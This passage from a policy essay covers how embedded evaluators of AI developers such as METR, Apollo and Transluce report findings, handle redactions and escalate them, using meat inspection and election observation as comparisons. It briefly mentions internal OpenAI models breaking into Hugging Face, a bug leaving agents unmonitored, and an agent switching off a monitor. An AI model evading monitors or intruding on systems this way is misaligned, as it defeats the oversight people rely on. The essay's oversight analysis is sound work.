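California could close this gap by adding independent evaluators to its list, but developers don't have to wait for that. The European directive lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, and nothing obvious prevents an American developer from appointing its evaluators to do this. Employees could then report concerns to the evaluators through the company's official channel, and the company would find it hard to call that a breach of trust.

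## Publishing findings and forcing a response

Inspectors can find a violation, prove it and report it accurately, and still change nothing. The people who receive their findings may weaken them, keep them secret or fail to act on them. In 2024 ten Americans died in an outbreak traced to a meat plant where inspectors had been recording problems for the previous year.

### Boar's Head, 2024

Boar's Head supplies sliced meat to deli counters across the United States. Its plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made liverwurst and other ready-to-eat meats under the federal mark of inspection, but the inspectors who visited it worked for the state. The Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962 lets the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) use state employees to enforce federal meat rules. The department pays part of the cost and remains responsible for the results.

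Federal officials assessed the plant in the autumn of 2022 and described major deficiencies in its physical condition, including rust and mould, but let it keep operating. Between August 2023 and early August 2024, the state inspectors filed 69 records of violations, describing insects, mould, dripping condensation and old meat on equipment. In February 2024 an inspector noted puddles of blood on the floor and a rancid smell in a cooler.

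Each record required the company to correct one fault. The company would correct it and carry on, and then similar faults would turn up again. Correcting 69 faults one at a time can make a company look cooperative in the records, but having that many in a year also shows that it can't keep its plant clean.

People began falling ill with Listeria in late May. In July, Maryland health officials found the bacterium in an unopened liverwurst from a shop. Boar's Head recalled its liverwurst on 26 July and four days later extended the recall to more than 7 million pounds of meat from Jarratt. USDA suspended the plant on 31 July. By the end of the outbreak, 61 people in 19 states had fallen ill, including the ten who died. In September the company closed the plant indefinitely and permanently stopped making liverwurst.

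The law already lets USDA suspend a plant that repeatedly fails on sanitation, which forces production to stop. But the people writing the records worked for Virginia, while federal managers who did not see the plant every day decided whether to suspend it. In December 2024 the department promised closer supervision of state inspectors, wider testing for Listeria and more follow-up at plants with repeated problems. A month later it released a review in which it blamed poor sanitation, including condensation that dripped onto exposed meat and damaged floors that held moisture.

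Those changes are sensible, but they still rely on a manager noticing a pattern and choosing to act. A stricter rule would automatically stop production after a set number of similar violations in three months unless a named federal official signed a decision to let it continue, which few officials would have wanted to do for Jarratt.

### Supreme Beef v. USDA, 2001

USDA had tried something like an automatic rule before, and lost in court. From 1996 it tested ground beef for salmonella and required each plant to keep the share of contaminated samples below 7.5%. A plant that failed three rounds of tests would lose its inspectors and so have to close.

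Supreme Beef, a Texas company that supplied school lunches, failed all three rounds of salmonella testing. In the first round, 47% of its samples contained salmonella. When USDA moved to close the plant by withdrawing its inspectors in late 1999, the company sued, and a federal judge blocked the closure. A federal appeals court agreed with the judge in December 2001.

The law let USDA act against meat from plants with "insanitary conditions". The appeals judges reasoned that salmonella often arrives in the meat a grinder buys from slaughterhouses, so a clean plant could fail the test while a dirty one with a better supplier passed. This was a reasonable reading of the law's wording. The test accurately measured salmonella in the meat consumers would get, but the law made closure depend on conditions in the plant.

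AI evaluators could run into the same problem. California's SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks or making false statements about catastrophic risk. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so an evaluator could prove that a model is dangerous without proving that anyone has broken the law.

USDA kept testing after it lost the case, and later began publishing results for individual chicken plants. Its economists found that salmonella in those plants fell after the department announced its plan to publish. Publication worked partly because restaurants and supermarkets could buy their chicken elsewhere.

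### Why election observers endorse flawed elections

Election observers' only power is to publish their findings, and they sometimes use it badly. The political scientist Judith Kelley collected reports from more than 600 international missions that observed elections between 1975 and 2004. In *Monitoring Democracy* (2012), she showed that some missions endorsed elections even though the body of their reports described serious cheating.

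Kelley found several patterns in these endorsements. Observers were more lenient when there had been violence before the vote, apparently because they feared a harsh verdict would cause more. They gave credit to countries that had improved since the last election. They excused subtle cheating, such as biased rules for registering candidates, more readily than stuffed ballot boxes. Missions also tended to be lenient toward countries that mattered to their sponsors or member governments.

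Some of these motives are respectable, since an observer who expects a riot has good reason to choose words carefully. But a reader can't tell whether "broadly acceptable" means that the vote was fair or that the mission was afraid to say otherwise. Observers could avoid much of this ambiguity by publishing their findings separately from their advice on how the loser should respond.

Kenya's presidential election of 8 August 2017 shows how much timing matters. Two days after the vote, while officials were still collecting results, missions from the European Union, the African Union, the Carter Center and others gave broadly favourable accounts of the voting. John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, who co-led the Carter Center's mission, praised the electoral commission's work. The next day, the commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54% to 45%.

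On 1 September Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the election by four votes to two, the first time a court in Africa had overturned a presidential result. The judges found that the commission had not transmitted and verified the results as the law required, but they did not find that Odinga had won. The commission had declared a winner before it had the official forms from thousands of polling stations, and it did not give the court full access to its computer servers when ordered to.

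The observers replied that they had never endorsed the final result. In their statements, they had assessed the voting and the early counting, and had said that the tallying was not over. Several missions had also urged anyone with a complaint to go to court, as Odinga did. The official result may also have been right about who won. A Kenyan citizens' group had estimated the result from a random sample of about 1,700 polling stations, and its figures matched the official ones.

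This is a fair defence of the text, but the missions knew how newspapers and the government would use it. Few people read the paragraph about unfinished tallying. The missions could have said in the headline that tallying was unfinished, or withheld any overall judgement until they had compared the polling stations' forms with the declared totals. Odinga boycotted the second election in October, and Kenyatta won it with 98% of the vote.

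### Inspections with penalties behind them

Inspection can still be useful despite these failures. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied a programme in which California's workplace safety agency randomly chose businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. The inspectors could fine employers and order them to remove hazards. The researchers matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

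Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected businesses lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. They estimated that an average inspection saved about $355,000 in injury costs and lost earnings over five years, far more than it cost the agency.

Random selection makes this unusually strong evidence that inspection itself prevented injuries. It can't separate the effect of the visit from the effect of the threat of a fine, since the two came together. The inspectors also knew what to look for. A missing saw guard is much easier to recognise, and to order someone to fix, than a model that might deceive its developer.

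Publicising a penalty can greatly increase its effect. In *Regulation by Shame* (2020), Johnson studied a federal policy of issuing press releases about workplace safety fines above a threshold, usually $40,000. After a press release, similar workplaces within five kilometres of the offender had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that the government would need about 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Frontier developers already read what evaluators publish about their rivals, so a public finding against one developer might have a similar effect if it were specific enough for the others to recognise their own faults in it.

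### What evaluators may publish about Anthropic

No standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The terms vary by contract, and Anthropic's have already changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review, which was written for METR, or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the METR team in its offices, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

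Anthropic can still redact evaluators' reports. Amodei had proposed limiting redactions to material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to third parties. Charnock and colleagues note that he ruled out removing a finding just because it was unfavourable. The terms for METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic were looser. They let the company redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

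In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a better reason for secrecy than most hosts have, because faster AI research is the risk METR was assessing. But some of the redacted evidence was so sensitive that METR struggled to describe what was missing.

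Readers can take METR's word, but they can't check its reasoning. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a serious problem while the science is so young. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Accountants agree on what it means for a company's books to be in order, but AI evaluators have no comparable standards for safety, and Cotra doubts they will develop them if everyone has to rely on private judgement.

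A dispute over one number shows what outsiders miss when they read only the public version of a lab's report. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

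The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two, but it left out the company's doubt, much as an observer mission's verdict can leave out the problems in the body of its report. People outside Anthropic know about the difference only because METR read both versions and was free to discuss them. METR's November report had most of its best evidence redacted, but NPR reports that it still raised concern about how close the top companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

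Anthropic could let outsiders check more without helping its rivals. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Information about how a company trains its models goes out of date quickly, so each redaction could expire after a year or so unless Anthropic gave a reason to renew it.

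### What evaluators may publish about OpenAI

OpenAI's terms restrict the company more in one respect. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees tell it.

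Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish any results about such models. This is the most worrying restriction in either company's programme, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal ones. If Transluce found signs that another internal model might do the same, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. OpenAI may want to keep unreleased products secret, which is reasonable for a few months, but the ban should end when the model is released, or after a fixed period if it never is.

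| Evaluation | What the company may remove or block | What the evaluator may disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues for METR, on Anthropic's August risk report | Any part, or the whole review | Whether Anthropic made redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, November report | Any non-public information | That redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer | Any non-public information, apart from an agreed description of scope and terms | How significant the redactions are |
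| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The right to disclose redactions is valuable, but only if evaluators use it to say bluntly what is missing. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's earlier report on four developers left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers learn little from "Some material has been removed," but they can judge how far to rely on the main conclusion if evaluators write "We can't show you the evidence for our main conclusion."

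Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block a report as long as the public still learns that the assessment took place, with its purpose and dates. They think it might persuade reluctant companies to take part, though it would also let them hide bad findings. Readers could treat a missing report as a bad sign, since a company with a good one would want it published, but they could not tell a minor embarrassment from a serious danger. An exit clause may be acceptable for a first pilot at a company that has never admitted outside assessors, but Anthropic and OpenAI already have.

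### Time to fix a flaw before publication

Constantin reports that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and OpenAI lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols for embedded assessments. Such a delay is clearly right for some findings. If an evaluator discovers how an agent can switch off a monitor, publishing the method immediately would help other agents and attackers more than the public.

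Evaluators need to separate such flaws from findings that are merely embarrassing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* does this by treating a problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do real harm with it, and a specific technical fix exists. Transluce tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before publishing, as computer security researchers do. The policy puts most problems with how a model behaves in a separate category.

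The delay before publication also needs an end date that the developer can't move. Google's security researchers usually give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish it even if the company hasn't fixed it. A known deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry. If publication waits until the developer announces a fix, the developer can keep a finding secret by never finishing the fix.

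### Apollo's complaint

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Apollo considers OpenAI's limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said OpenAI took the pilot to cover only "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from definitively answering its main questions, which are whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users and whether the safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

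OpenAI disagrees. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said assessors are getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive models and tools, according to NPR. Mowshowitz also fairly points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone. A narrow study of one training run may still find something important, as METR's short pilot at Anthropic did.

Apollo's study is too narrow to support a broad reassurance. If Apollo finds nothing, OpenAI could still truthfully announce that outside experts spent four months inside the company and found no evidence of subversion, and most people would take that to mean the models are safe. If Apollo can't reach an answer, it should say so in the first sentence of its report and name the access that would have settled the question. It is a good sign that Apollo has complained in public while the pilot is still running, because many evaluators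 would have waited until they had secured the next contract.

### Who hears about a serious finding

At Boar's Head, the records reached people who could have stopped production, but no rule required them to decide whether to do so. Charnock and colleagues describe a process that would escalate a serious AI finding to people with increasing authority.

The evaluators would first take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would formally answer for the company's response. This is quick and fits how companies already work. Cooperation can be enough when the fix is easy. METR found a bug at Anthropic that left agents unmonitored if another agent had started them, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But a senior employee may play down a finding that would delay an important model, or may lose the argument with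 the chief executive.

Unresolved findings would then go to the board or another oversight body. OpenAI has the clearer arrangement. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, directly if necessary. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it told Delaware's attorney general that this committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee would use that power against management.

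For Anthropic, Charnock and colleagues suggest the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The trust can change who sits on the board, but that is a slow way to deal with a model that may already be dangerous. Anthropic should name a group of directors who can halt a training run or a release, and let METR contact them without going through management.

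Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report in the most serious cases, such as a likely violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The contract would set the threshold for reporting and name the recipient. Charnock and colleagues admit that developers may refuse to sign such a clause while assessments remain voluntary. Even without the clause, the contract should preserve any right the evaluators have to report wrongdoing as whistleblowers.

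Escalating a finding is of little use if nobody knows whether the company acted on it. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable and reasons for rejecting the others. They also want evaluators to report at least every quarter and list what remains undone. Evaluators who stay in the building can test whether a fix works, but those on a short pilot may never find out.

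### Who could order a developer to stop

| Who | What they can do about a serious finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Stop training, internal use or release | Pays the commercial price of stopping |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Require safety measures or halt a release | Untested against management |
| California's attorney general | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | The law gives no power to withdraw a model |
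| European Commission | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Covers the EU market |

Companies sometimes slow down by choice. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. But the whole industry was alarmed then, and both companies had just been embarrassed. A company may be less willing to slow down when a rival is about to release a better model. None of the dated commitments under the White House accord requires a company to do what its auditor recommends.

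The EU's powers are much stronger on paper. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, the same as for withholding information.

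An outside evaluator's report could start this process. The Act sets up a panel of independent scientists who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a concrete risk, and the Office can then evaluate the model itself. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and accept binding promises instead of issuing an order, which is sensible for most problems but slow for an urgent one. A withdrawal order also wouldn't stop a company from using a model inside its own offices in San Francisco, where several of the worst risks arise.

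### What a developer would lose by ignoring a bad report

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year. Evaluators find a serious flaw, and fixing it would delay a new model by a month and cost $500 million in sales. A $1 million fine in California would be a five-hundredth of those lost sales. The maximum EU fine would be $1.2 billion, but ignoring the report would still be cheaper unless the developer thought the chance of paying the full fine was above about 42%.

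A withdrawal order is a bigger threat. If a fifth of the company's sales are in the EU, an order would cost it about $670 million a month in lost sales. The threat of lost sales is also why meat plants obey inspectors. But the Commission has not announced a withdrawal order, and a developer may doubt that the Commission would take a popular model away from millions of Europeans and their employers.

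In the United States, a company that ignored a report would mainly risk its reputation. Customers could leave, researchers could resign and legislators could write stricter laws. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a broken public promise as deception. The harm to the company could be large, but it depends on outsiders understanding what the evaluators found. A company that can redact the evidence can therefore ignore the report with less risk.

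A developer that wants people to believe its promises could commit, in its contract with the evaluators, to stop a model's release and wider internal use if they report a serious flaw in writing. The pause would last until the board's safety committee replied. The committee could still let the model go ahead, but its members would have to sign the decision, give their reasons and publish that they had overruled the evaluators. The evaluators would not need a veto and the developer would keep control of its models, but it could not ignore the report, because doing nothing would keep the model on hold.
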